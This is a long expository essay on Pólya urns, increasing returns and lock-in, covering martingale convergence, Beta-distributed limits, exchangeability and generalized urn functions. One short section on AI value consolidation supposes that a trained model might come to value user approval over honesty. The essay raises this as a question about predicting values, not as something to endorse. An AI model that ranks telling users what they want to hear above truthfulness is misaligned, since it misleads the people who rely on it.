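# Pólya urns and increasing returns as models of lock-in that is certain to happen but hard to predict

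## Settling is not the same as being predictable

In a self-reinforcing process, each event makes further events of the same kind more likely. Mathematicians study such processes with Pólya urns, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same colour, making that colour more likely to be drawn again. Economists speak of increasing returns when a product, technology or convention becomes more attractive as more people choose it. Many of these processes are certain to settle down in the long run, but they settle somewhere different each time they run from the same start.

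*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), describes an imaginary island where cars arrive at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no bias toward left or right, but the more drivers keep to one side, the more any other driver gains by joining them. At first, some drive on each side. Then one side gets far enough ahead by chance that the remaining drivers join it, and eventually everyone drives on the same side. An observer who knows all this can be confident that one side will win but cannot say which.

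Economists had long known of such situations and had mostly treated them as a dead end. In *Increasing Returns*, a short account of his own work, Arthur recalls that Alfred Marshall suggested in 1890 that where several firms each enjoy increasing returns, the market goes to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Economists could list the possible end states but could not tell which would occur. Arthur proposed to model the build-up of a market as a process in which small random events would sometimes favor one firm and sometimes another. Four top journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* published a version of it, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

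People often run together four claims about processes like the one on the island:

- The process settles.
- It settles in the same place in every run, a run being one complete playing-out from the start.
- An observer can forecast the place.
- Small changes made later cannot move it from that place.

The island settles on one side of the road and then resists change. But a second island with the same drivers and roads could settle on the other side, and nobody could predict the side beforehand. For other processes, including some very simple ones, some of these four claims are true and others are false.

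### Coins, urns and circles

As a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, the share of heads settles toward one half, even though individual tosses keep coming up both heads and tails. After 100 tosses the share is typically within about 5 percentage points of one half, and after 10,000 tosses within about half a point. When people say that an urn or a market has settled, they usually mean that the fraction of balls or adopters belonging to one option has settled in this way.

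The share of heads converges to one half almost surely, which means that, with probability one, it eventually enters any given band around one half, however narrow, and stays there. Exceptions are conceivable, since a coin could land heads for ever, or heads could outnumber tails two to one for ever. But the chance of *n* heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, and all the exceptional sequences together have probability zero. This is true only of infinite runs. As Arthur notes of his own market model, when the number of adopters is finite, the exceptional sequences make up a definite proportion of the possible ones, so a result that is certain in the limit has a probability somewhat below one in a real market.

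The share of red in a Pólya urn that starts with one red ball and one black also settles almost surely, but it settles on a random limit, a value that differs from run to run. Posch (1994), in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, cites Pólya's proof that the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. A final share between 10 and 20 per cent red is therefore as likely as one between 45 and 55. The best single guess before the first draw is one half, and it misses by 25 percentage points on average. More draws do not make this guess more accurate, because they bring the urn closer to its own final share, which is unlikely to be one half.

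A process can be predictable in the long run even when its past influences every step, so that influence alone does not explain why Pólya's urn is harder to predict than the coin. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, shows this with an urn that differs from Pólya's in one detail: the ball added has the opposite colour to the ball drawn. Each draw changes the odds of the next, yet every run settles at half and half. Suppose the urn is 60 per cent maroon and 40 per cent brown. Maroon comes up in 60 per cent of draws, and each of those draws adds a brown ball, so the share of brown rises back above 40 per cent. Page separates processes in which history shapes single outcomes from those in which it shapes the long-run result. Evidence that yesterday's events influenced today's shows only that history shapes single outcomes.

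A process can also fail to settle at all and remain perfectly predictable. Page gives the example of two political parties that take turns at the top of the ballot. The name at the top never stops changing, and anyone who knows whose turn came last can forecast every future election's ballot. (The share of elections in which each party has come first does settle, at one half, which is another reason to say which quantity one has in mind.)

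Posch describes a less orderly cycle. Two players repeat a game, each with an urn holding one type of ball for each of two actions. A player draws a ball, takes that action, and adds more balls of the same type the higher the payoff. If the game has an outcome from which each player would lose by switching alone (a strict Nash equilibrium), the process converges. No such outcome exists in a game where one player gains when their actions match and the other gains when they differ, because one of them always has a reason to change. Posch proves that in this case, with positive probability, the share of one ball type in each urn cycles forever. The cycling slows over time because each round moves the shares by less than the one before.

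Shrinking steps are therefore not enough to show that the ordinary Pólya urn settles. Its steps shrink in the same way, but that it settles has to be proved separately. Even Posch's circling runs have a random limit, because the pair of shares approaches one particular loop, which varies from run to run.

### What "predictable" and "ergodic" mean

Arthur defined predictability formally. In his definition, *xₙ* is the market share of technology A after *n* customers have chosen. The outcome is predictable if an observer can construct, before the process starts, a sequence of forecasts whose distance from the actual *xₙ* goes to zero with probability one as *n* grows. The early forecasts may be wrong.

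The outcome is ergodic, in Arthur's sense, if different sequences of small events lead in all likelihood to the same market outcome. Formally, the distance between the shares *xₙ* and *x′ₙ* in two runs goes to zero with probability one. Coin tossing is both predictable and ergodic, while the Pólya urn is neither.

The two definitions describe the same processes, provided that the observer knows the rules and the odds. If one sequence of forecasts is right for almost every run, then any two runs close in on the forecasts and therefore on each other. Conversely, if any two runs close in on each other, the observer can simulate a run and use its shares as the forecast, because the real run will close in on them.

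The claims still need separate names, because real observers rarely know the rules and nothing more. Someone who doesn't know the rules may be unable to forecast a process that ends in the same place every time, at least until one run has finished. A process whose runs end far apart may still be predictable to someone who knows more than the rules. For example, if a system has two traps that it can't leave once inside, its end state depends on where it starts, but an observer who sees it start in one of the traps knows it will finish there.

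This bears on a debate about path dependence, in which an end state depends on the order or outcome of earlier events. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, critics of the idea, associated it with unpredictability and potential inefficiency. Paul David, a leading advocate, answered in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000) that path dependence itself implies neither, and that some classes of non-ergodic process have predictable outcomes. He is right on this narrow logical point, as the two traps illustrate.

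The literature does not agree on what "ergodic" means. Page calls a process with finitely many states ergodic if it can get from any state to any other by some route. By that definition, the alternating ballot is ergodic even though the name at the top never settles. Arthur's definition compares the paths of two runs and is more useful for asking whether repeated runs would end up alike.

### Unpredictable to whom?

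Arthur defines "historical small events" as events or conditions that lie outside the observer's knowledge. They need not be small in themselves or physically random. On the island they might include a driver's reaction, a dog running into the road, or the timing of a traffic light. An observer with infinitely detailed knowledge of them could presumably work out the winning side in advance. Arthur explicitly takes the position associated with Laplace, that with complete knowledge of the world even dice become determinate, so his argument does not depend on pure chance.

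His market model works the same way. The observer knows every customer type and every payoff, and lacks only the times at which customers choose. As far as the observer can tell, the next customer is equally likely to be of either type, so the market's history looks like a series of coin tosses. Someone who had the list of customers in order could predict the whole history. Whether the market is predictable therefore depends on what the person predicting it knows.

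Arthur speculated that there might be limits, even in principle, to how far better information could improve prediction. He imagined forecasters who had full knowledge of future wars, earthquakes, cartels and inventions and could describe supply and demand perfectly. Their models would still be finite, so they would miss some small events, which increasing returns could amplify into large differences. He compared the difficulty to weather forecasting, where the network of instruments would have to be finer than the smallest eddy. The argument applies only where feedback amplifies small events. Under diminishing returns, missing them has little effect on the forecast because they average out.

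Arthur's observer can predict with probability one that a single technology will take the market, and can calculate the odds for each, but cannot predict which will win. Franchini and Balzan (2022), in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*, describe a model in which each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers, such as three, which of two products they bought, and then buys the majority's choice. One of the two companies reaches a monopoly almost surely, but if they start level, the rule favours neither. A process can also reach uniformity through changes to its past outcomes. *Revised-Path Dependence* analyses a process in which, at every step, a randomly chosen past outcome changes to match the current one, until all the outcomes are identical.

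### Hard to change, and possibly worse

Arthur's other two definitions concern whether an outcome can be changed and whether it is a good one. He calls the outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in the returns to one technology, made from any stage onward, can affect how many people choose each technology at some later stage. The outcome on the island is not flexible once one side of the road has become standard. A small payment to individual drivers will not persuade them to drive against the traffic, although an order switching everybody to the other side on the same night might work.

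Inflexibility alone does not show that feedback is at work. If half of all customers want A and half want B, whatever anyone else has bought, a sufficiently small subsidy changes nobody's mind. The market is inflexible, but it predictably splits about evenly between A and B. Lock-in, as David defines it, is more specific than inflexibility. It means that the system has entered a region around a stable state and cannot leave without an outside force or shock. David also cautions that in "lock-in by small historical events", the events select one of several stable states but do not make it stable. A dog in the road may explain why the islanders drive on the left, but they keep doing so because the other drivers do.

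Finally, the outcome is efficient in Arthur's sense if, at every stage, no choice people made gave either type of customer less benefit than the choices they passed up would have. Increasing returns do not guarantee this. The side of the road the island settles on may be worse for the drivers collectively, so its winning doesn't show that it was better. But David points out that a system can also lock in to a state that is the best available, or exactly as good as the alternatives.

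### The question about AI

The distinction between settling and being predictable also applies to arguments about what advanced AI systems will come to value. Training might leave a model with conflicting preferences, such as one for telling users the truth and another for telling them what they would like to hear. Value consolidation is the process by which an AI with conflicting preferences comes to act on one more coherent set. The essay *Value systematization* proposes a mechanism in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. The model might then come to treat honesty as what matters and pleasantness as a way of delivering it, or approval as what matters and honesty as a frequent means of getting it. Either result would be coherent, but people who deal with the model would have good reason to care which one they got.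 Even if we knew that the model's values would become coherent, we would still need to know whether similar training runs end up with similar values, and whether anybody could tell in advance what those values would be.

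## The basic Pólya urn: every run settles at its own share

The basic Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn goes back with one new ball of the same colour. F. Eggenberger and George Pólya published the scheme in 1923. According to Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Pólya meant it to model the spread of infectious disease, among other things, where each case makes further cases more likely.

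The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, compared with 1/4 for two heads from a fair coin. Three reds in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, compared with 1/8 for three heads.

Two reds and a black can come in three orders, each with probability 1/12, so together they also have probability 1/4. By symmetry, one red and two blacks has probability 1/4, and so does three blacks. After three draws, the number of reds is therefore equally likely to be zero, one, two or three.

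This pattern holds for any number of draws. A particular order with *k* reds in *n* draws has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the probability of drawing *k* reds in total is 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is. After 99 draws, for example, a run has a 1 in 100 chance of having produced no reds. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) gives this proof. Feedback makes each lopsided sequence more likely than each balanced one, but there are fewer lopsided sequences, and the two effects cancel exactly.

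### Why each run settles

To show that the urn settles, we have to follow a single run from draw to draw. The even spread of totals is not enough. If someone replaced the share with a new random one at every step, the shares would be just as evenly spread at each stage, but no run would ever settle.

Suppose the urn holds three red balls and two black, so 60 per cent are red. With probability 0.6 the next draw is red and the red share rises to 4/6, about 67 per cent. With probability 0.4 it is black and the red share falls to 3/6. The expected share after the draw is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as the present share. This holds whatever the urn contains. If *R* of the *N* balls are red and *x* = *R*/*N*, the expected number of red balls after the next draw is *R* + *x*, out of *N* + 1, so the expected share is (*R* + *x*)/(*N* + 1) = (*Nx* + *x*)/(*N* + 1) = *x*.

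So the rich get richer here only in the number of balls. A colour with 60 per cent of the balls gains, on average, 60 per cent of the new ones, which keeps its share where it was. (Rules that give the leader more than its share of the new balls lead to very different end states.)

A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, always equals its present value. The red share is a martingale bounded between zero and one. Joseph Doob proved that a bounded martingale converges almost surely.

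The proof works by showing that if the red share kept swinging back and forth, a trader could expect to make money from a fair game, which is impossible. If a ticket's price always equals the red share, a trader can buy one whenever the price falls below 0.4 and sell it when the price rises above 0.6, earning at least 0.2 per completed round. The trader can lose money only on a ticket still unsold when trading stops, and that loss can't exceed the purchase price, which was below 0.4. Because the price is a martingale, the trader's expected profit is zero, so the average number of completed rounds can be at most 0.4/0.2 = 2, however long the trading goes on. Infinitely many swings between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore have probability zero. The same argument works for every other pair of levels, so the share must converge to a single value.

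The steps in Posch's circling games also shrink, but those games never settle. Each draw changes the share by less than 1/*N*, but the sum of 1/*N* over all future draws is infinite, so a persistent push in one direction could carry the share any distance. In Pólya's urn, the average change is zero. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) gives the variance of a single step, which for the basic urn is *x*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1)². The share settles because these variances also have a finite sum.

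Pemantle remarks that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they understand a random limit, and that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it and given it their own names, such as "lock-in" in economics. However, the urn is not locked in by David's definition, because no stable state attracts it. A run settles at 70 per cent red, for example, only because each new ball is a smaller part of the total than the one before. If someone tipped in extra black balls, nothing would pull the share back to 70 per cent.

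### Where the runs end up

If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black, the final share follows what statisticians call the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. The chance of a final share close to *x* is proportional to *x*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁻¹. The derivation extends the calculation for one ball of each colour. A particular order of *k* reds and *n* − *k* blacks now has probability

*a*(*a* + 1)…(*a* + *k* − 1) × *b*(*b* + 1)…(*b* + *n* − *k* − 1) ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)…(*a* + *b* + *n* − 1)],

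because the number of red balls rises by one at each red draw, the number of black balls rises by one at each black draw, and the total rises by one every time. Multiply this by the number of orders, and let *n* grow while *k*/*n* stays close to *x*. The red factors then grow like *k*ᵃ⁻¹, the black factors like (*n* − *k*)ᵇ⁻¹, and the divisor like *n*ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁻¹. What remains is *x*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁻¹ times a constant, divided by *n*. The division by *n* is there because the possible shares lie about 1/*n* apart.

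With one ball of each colour, both exponents are zero and the curve is flat, so the limit is uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.289. With 100 balls of each colour, the curve is a narrow hump around one half, with a standard deviation of 0.035, and about 95 per cent of runs end between 43 and 57 per cent red. Both urns follow the same rule and have a random limit that averages one half, but a guess of "about half" would nearly always be close for the urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour.

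How predictable the final share is depends on the size of the starting stock relative to the additions. For an urn that starts with *a* balls of one colour and *b* of the other, and gains *S* balls after each draw, *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* gives the limiting share of the first colour as Beta(*a*/*S*, *b*/*S*). An urn that starts with 100 of each colour and gains 100 balls at every draw is therefore no easier to predict than one that starts with one of each and gains one. If the urn starts with one of each and gains ten at a time, the limit is Beta(0.1, 0.1), which is concentrated near 0 and 1. In about four runs out of five, one colour's share settles above 90 per cent, though the other's almost surely stays above zero.

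### How the forecast improves during a run

After *n* draws of which *k* were red, the urn holds *a* + *k* red balls and *b* + *n* − *k* black. Later draws depend only on these contents, so the urn now behaves like a new Pólya urn with a larger starting stock. The final share of red therefore follows Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*), and the best forecast of it is the present share.

The first draw from the one-and-one urn already helps a lot in predicting the final share. If it is red, red's expected final share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and red has a 3/4 chance of ending up with the majority. If the second draw is also red, that chance rises to 7/8.

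When the urn holds *N* balls and the red share is *x*, the variance of the final share is *x*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1). After *n* draws from an urn that started with *a* + *b* balls, the remaining variance is on average (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*) of the initial variance. Removing an average of 90 per cent of the initial variance therefore takes nine times as many draws as there were starting balls. The urn that started with one ball of each colour needs 18 draws, and the urn that started with 100 of each needs 1,800.

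The small urn starts with far more uncertainty, so it is not necessarily the more predictable one. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the best forecast, in percentage points.

| Draws so far | Start with 1 and 1 | Start with 100 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.9 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 1,800 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

After 132 draws, the typical forecast error for the small urn falls to the large urn's starting level. By 1,800 draws, the two urns are about equally easy to forecast.

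These figures are averages across runs. If all of the first 18 draws from the one-and-one urn are red, which happens in one run in 19, the remaining standard deviation is a little under 5 points. If the draws split nine and nine, it is about 11 points.

*Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* plots five simulated runs of 1,000 draws each from the one-and-one urn. Each run levels off at a different height, and according to the textbook, very little variation remains after about the first 100 draws. That fits the table, since an error of 4 points is hard to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 100.

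### The order of the draws carries no information

Drawing two reds and a black has the same probability in any order. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. Red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, and so does black, red, red. All three come to 1/12. The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4, because the urn gains one ball per draw, and the numerators are always 1, 1 and 2 in some order.

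A sequence with this property is exchangeable. *Do Finetti* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if rearranging any finite number of its positions leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. If the first two draws from the one-and-one urn are red, the chance that the 1,000th draw is red is 3/4, the same as for the third. An observer who sees only draws 999 and 1,000, and finds both red, should likewise put the chance that the first draw was red at 3/4. The later draws cannot have influenced the first, but they are as good evidence about it as early draws are about later ones.

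Page objects to using Pólya's urn as the standard example of path dependence because the chances at each draw depend on which outcomes have occurred but not on their order. He calls such processes "phat-dependent" and reserves "path-dependent" for those in which the order matters. He points out that historians usually care a great deal about sequence. Under the broader definition, which requires only that the end state depend on the outcomes of earlier events, the urn is still path-dependent.

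Page's point and the common claim that early draws matter most are both right, because they hold different things fixed. *History Matters*, an article on teaching the subject to economics students, describes the urn's final proportion as depending on chance "and in particular on the early draws made". Changing the first draw from black to red would raise the expected final share of red from 1/3 to 2/3, whereas changing the 101st draw would raise it by only 1/103, or about one percentage point. The first draw has the larger effect because it also alters the odds of the next 99. Once those have happened and an observer can count the balls, the ball added first has no more weight than the ball added hundredth.

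### Created or revealed?

In 1931 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that any infinite exchangeable sequence with two possible outcomes per item has exactly the same probabilities as a two-stage procedure without feedback. In that procedure, someone picks a hidden share at random, once, and then repeatedly tosses a coin whose chance of landing red is that share. For Pólya's urn, the hidden share follows the same Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution as the limit, as *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) sets out. Because a procedure without feedback gives the same probabilities as the urn, it is hard to say what effect the urn's history has.

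The one-and-one urn therefore matches a coin that lands red with a fixed probability *p*, where *p* is equally likely to be anything between zero and one. The chance of two reds in two tosses is *p*², which averages 1/3 over all values of *p*, as in the urn. The tosses don't affect one another, but an observer who doesn't know *p* should still expect red more strongly after seeing red, because each red is evidence that the coin favours red. After *k* reds in *n* tosses, the observer should put the chance of another red at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the proportion of red balls in the urn after the same draws.

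Statisticians use the match in the other direction, using the urn to learn about an unknown probability. *A nonparametric urn-based approach to interacting failing systems* (2010), which models loan defaults this way, treats the starting balls as prior knowledge. Someone who starts with 100 balls of each colour is already fairly sure that the coin is close to fair and needs a lot of evidence to think otherwise, while someone who starts with one of each has hardly any opinion and learns fast.

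In the urn, the draws create the final share, while in the coin version they reveal a share that existed from the start. Even a million records from separate runs could not show which process produced them, because every possible sequence has the same probability under both. For example, the colour drawn first in the urn ends up in the majority in three runs out of four, because its early advantage makes it more likely to be drawn again. A coin with a hidden, uniformly distributed bias gives the same three out of four, because the first toss usually lands on the side the coin favours.

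The economist James Heckman studied this problem in labour markets, where people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations. Unemployment may itself change people's prospects or preferences, which he calls true state dependence. Or people may have differed all along in ways that nobody measured, so that past unemployment only identifies those who were always more at risk.

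The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. Heckman cites Edmund Phelps's argument that a short-term policy against unemployment also lowers it in the long run, because people who keep working do not lose experience. He attributes the opposite view to Cripps and Tarling, who hold that being unemployed has no lasting effect on people, so the same policy has no long-term effect.

Heckman represents each person by an urn. In one scheme people have different urns whose contents never change, and in another they start with identical urns whose contents change with each draw. He notes that the two schemes generate identical sequences if the second is a strict Pólya urn and the fixed urns in the first vary according to a Beta distribution. Researchers then cannot tell the schemes apart using data that follow the same people over many years.

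An experiment can distinguish the urn from the hidden coin. Suppose someone forces the first result to be red. In the urn, they then add a red ball as usual, which raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. With the coin, forcing one toss doesn't change the bias, so the expected final share stays at 1/2.

Pemantle's construction of the urn makes the causal claim more exact. Each draw uses a new random number between zero and one, and the draw is red if the number is no larger than the current share of red. Suppose two urns start with one ball of each colour, the first draw is forced to be red in one and black in the other, and both use the same random numbers from then on. The urn with the forced red can never fall behind in red balls, because any number low enough to give red in the other urn also gives red in this one. Changing only the first draw from black to red therefore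 raises the final share of red by 1/3 on average.

Guo and colleagues describe an urn with two compartments in which an agent secretly replaces a ball drawn from the left compartment with a white one. The experimenter, unaware of the swap, adds a white ball to the left compartment, so the intervention changes the later draws. In their formal theory, which builds on de Finetti's theorem, forcing the value at one position does not, by contrast, change the probabilities at the others, just as with the hidden coin. Deciding which treatment suits a real case requires knowing how the process works physically, which cannot be learned from the record of outcomes alone.

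The two versions also differ in what an observer could have predicted. If the share was fixed from the start, someone who could inspect the coin could have forecast the share before the first toss. Inspecting the urn at the start would not help, because every run begins with one red ball and one black.

Pemantle calls the exchangeability of Pólya's draws "a stroke of luck", and small changes to the rule destroy it. In one of Heckman's schemes, a red draw adds a red ball but a black draw adds nothing. Starting from one ball of each, red then black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while black then red has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With enough records, a researcher could detect this difference and rule out any fixed hidden share.

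Ruling out a fixed share does not prove feedback, because hidden differences can change over time. In another of Heckman's schemes, someone regularly replaces some of the balls in each urn with random new ones, regardless of the draws. Past draws then help to predict future ones, even though they don't influence them, and older draws help less than recent ones.

Heckman tried to separate the explanations using records of married American women's employment from 1968 to 1974. After he allowed for unmeasured differences between the women, past work still strongly affected current work among those aged 45 to 59, but only weakly among those aged 30 to 44. Estimates that poorly handled these differences greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. His own method assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a normal distribution, and he acknowledges that the data would not identify the model if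 that distribution could change arbitrarily over time.

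## How the feedback rule decides which end states are possible

In Pólya's urn, the chance that the next ball is red always equals the share of red. In other processes, newcomers may join the majority with a probability greater than its share, or may take little notice of it. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, represented all such rules by an urn function *f*. If the share of red is *x*, the next ball is red with probability *f*(*x*) and black otherwise.

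A graph of *f*(*x*) against *x*, with the diagonal *y* = *x* added, shows the effect of a rule. Red's share tends to rise where the curve lies above the diagonal, because red gets more than its share of the new balls there, and tends to fall where the curve lies below it. In an urn of *N* balls, the expected change in red's share at the next draw is (*f*(*x*) − *x*)/(*N* + 1). A share at which the curve meets the diagonal is a fixed point, where the expected change is zero.

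For a fair coin, the curve is a horizontal line at one half. For Page's urn, which gains a ball of the colour opposite to the one drawn, it is the falling line *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*. Both lines meet the diagonal only at one half, so that is their only fixed point. For Pólya's urn, the curve is the diagonal itself, so every share is a fixed point.

### Fixed points are the only places to settle

Hill and colleagues proved that if *f* is continuous (its curve has no jumps), the share almost surely converges to a fixed point. The coin and Page's urn always end at one half because that is their only fixed point.

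Suppose that *f*(*x*) exceeds *x* by at least 0.05 whenever the share is between 0.3 and 0.4. Each draw then raises the share by at least 0.05/(*N* + 1) on average. By the time the urn is about seven and a half times as large, these increases add up to 0.1, enough to carry the share across the whole interval. Chance also moves the share, but in an urn of 10,000 balls all future chance movements combined have a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. So late in a run the share can cross the interval upwards but, in effect, can't get back. The same reasoning applies to every interval that contains no fixed point.

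A fixed point may still be one that no run ever reaches. Hill and colleagues showed that this depends on the slope of the curve, provided that *f* stays strictly between 0 and 1, so that neither colour ever becomes impossible:

- If the slope at a fixed point is below 1, the share converges to that point with positive probability.
- If the slope is above 1, the share converges to it with probability zero.

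If the slope at a fixed point is below 1, the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below. The share then tends to rise just to the left of the point and fall just to the right, so small disturbances die out and the point is an attractor. If the slope is above 1, the directions reverse and small departures tend to grow.

Keeping *f* strictly between 0 and 1 ensures that a run can get close to any attractor. If *f* were 1 at every share above 0.9, for example, a run that got above 0.9 would draw only red from then on and could never reach an attractor at 0.3.

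In a 1983 paper, Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski extended the results about stable and unstable points to urns with any number of colours (Zhu, 2009, *Nonlinear Pólya Urn Models and Self-Organizing Processes*).

### Why no run balances on an unstable point

At a fixed point, even an unstable one, the expected change is zero. Without chance, a share that started exactly on an unstable point would never leave, so it isn't obvious that a random run can't stay there. Pemantle, who proved in 1990 that a broad class of random processes avoid their unstable points, gives an argument in three steps.

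The first step is to imagine an observer watching a run. If the run were going to converge to the unstable point, the observer would eventually become almost certain that it would. It is therefore enough to show that at every stage, whatever has happened so far, the run has at least some fixed chance, say 5 per cent, of not converging there. The observer could then never become almost certain, so convergence to the point must have probability zero.

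The second step shows that chance can move the share far enough from the point. In an urn of *n* balls, the remaining chance movements have a combined standard deviation proportional to 1/√*n*, so with some fixed probability the share moves away from the point by a distance of that order.

In the last step, once the share has strayed from the point, the drift moves it further away on average. The share returns only if the remaining chance movements overcome both this drift and the distance already covered, and there is a fixed probability that they don't. The argument works at every size of urn because that distance and the remaining noise shrink at the same rate.

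A curve can also touch the diagonal at a point *p* without crossing it, so that the share drifts towards *p* on one side and away from it on the other. Pemantle (1991), in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, showed that a run can end at this touchpoint if the ratio (*f*(*x*) − *x*)/(*p* − *x*) approaches a value below 1/2 on the side where the share drifts towards *p*, but not if the value is above 1/2. The drift has to be weak enough for the share to approach *p* without ever passing it.

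### A majority rule with a threshold

In Franchini and Balzan's market model, each newcomer asks earlier customers what they bought and follows the majority. Suppose the newcomer asks three customers, chosen at random with replacement, and follows the majority with probability *p*, otherwise buying the other product. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives the possible final shares for this rule, which are easy to derive.

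If red's share is *x*, at least two of the three customers have red with probability 3*x*² − 2*x*³. Write *x* as 1/2 + *y*, so that *y* is red's lead over an even split. The probability of a red majority is then 1/2 + 3*y*/2 − 2*y*³, and the urn function is

*f*(*x*) = 1/2 + (2*p* − 1)(3*y*/2 − 2*y*³).

At *y* = 0 this equals one half, so an even split is always a fixed point. The slope there is 3(2*p* − 1)/2, which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 5/6. Setting *f*(*x*) equal to *x* and dividing by *y* gives the other fixed points:

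*x* = 1/2 ± ½√((6*p* − 5)/(2*p* − 1)).

When *p* is 5/6 or less, one half is the only fixed point and every run ends there. When *p* is above 5/6, one half is unstable, and every run ends at one of two other fixed points.

| Chance of following the majority | Possible final shares of red |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.84 | 62% or 38% |
| 0.90 | 85% or 15% |
| 0.95 | 94% or 6% |
| 1.00 | 100% or 0% |

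Newcomers favour the leading product whether *p* is above or below the threshold. Suppose red has 60 per cent of the market. With *p* = 0.8, the next customer buys red with probability 0.589. That is more than one half, so red's lead helps it, but it is less than 0.6, so red's share tends to fall. With *p* = 0.9, the probability is 0.618 and red's share tends to rise. Positive feedback therefore makes the outcome unpredictable only if it is strong enough to give the leading product more than its present share of new customers.

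At *p* = 0.9, an observer who knows the rule can tell before the first customer arrives that red's share will end at either 85.4 or 14.6 per cent. If the products start level, the two outcomes are equally likely. A forecast of one half, the best single guess for Pólya's urn, is then certain to miss by 35 percentage points, while a forecast of 85.4 per cent is exactly right in half of all runs.

The number of possible outcomes changes abruptly at the threshold, but the distance between them does not. At *p* = 0.84, an observer can't tell which product will lead but knows that the leader will finish with about 62 per cent. The uncertainty matters more when the end states are farther apart.

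Under David's definition, this urn, unlike Pólya's, is locked in once it is near an end state. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, of which 854 are red, and *p* is 0.9. If someone added 300 black balls, red's share would drop to 66 per cent, still above half, and would very probably climb back towards 85 per cent. Bringing red down to half would take 708 black balls, or ten times as many in an urn of 10,000 with the same share of red.

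### A certain limit can be impossibly far away

Some runs approach their limits very slowly. If the slope at an attractor is *s*, the average distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*¹⁻ˢ as the number of balls *n* grows. In the majority example with *p* = 0.8, the slope at one half is 0.9, so the urn must grow to 1,024 (2¹⁰) times its size to halve a small average lead.

An urn that Bernard Friedman introduced in 1949 gives a more extreme case. Each ball drawn goes back with some new balls of its own colour and some of the other. Suppose it goes back with 1,000 of its own colour and one of the other. David Freedman proved in 1965 that the share of red in such an urn converges almost surely to one half. Pemantle observes that many people who are used to Pólya's urn find this counterintuitive. The share converges to one half because the expected proportion of red among the new balls,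 as a function of the share of red, is a straight line with slope 999/1,001, very slightly below 1.

But if a run starts with one ball of each colour and the first draw is red, the urn then holds 1,001 red balls and two black, which makes it 99.8 per cent red. After a million more draws, the average share of red in such runs is still about 98.5 per cent. The urn would have to become about 10¹⁵⁰ times larger to halve the average distance from one half. Anyone who watched several of these urns would see some stay almost entirely red and others almost entirely black, and would reasonably conclude that the outcome was random and permanent. Over any period that people could observe, that description would be more useful than the limit, even though the limit is the same in every run.

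Freedman also showed that the slope determines whether early draws have a lasting effect in urns of this type. If the slope is above one half, red's lead in balls, divided by *n*ˢ, converges to a value that varies randomly from run to run. The shares still approach equality, but the early draws influence which colour is ahead and by roughly how many balls. If the slope is below one half, later random variation outweighs the early differences.

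### From equal shares to a single winner

Another family of rules has an adjustable feedback strength, a positive number *g*. If red has *i* balls and black has *j*, the next ball is red with probability *i*ᵍ/(*i*ᵍ + *j*ᵍ). When *g* = 1, this is Pólya's urn, and feedback is linear because each colour's chance is proportional to its count. When *g* is above 1, feedback is superlinear.

The urn function *f*(*x*) = *x*ᵍ/(*x*ᵍ + (1 − *x*)ᵍ) has slope *g* at one half. When 60 per cent of the balls are red, the chance of drawing red next is 55 per cent if *g* is 0.5 and 69 per cent if *g* is 2. An even split is therefore stable when *g* is below 1 and unstable when *g* is above 1, in which case the share of red goes to zero or one.

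The urn function does not show whether the losing colour ever stops gaining balls. A colour could be drawn infinitely often but so rarely that its share went to zero. Herman Rubin found an argument that settles this, and Burgess Davis published it in 1990.

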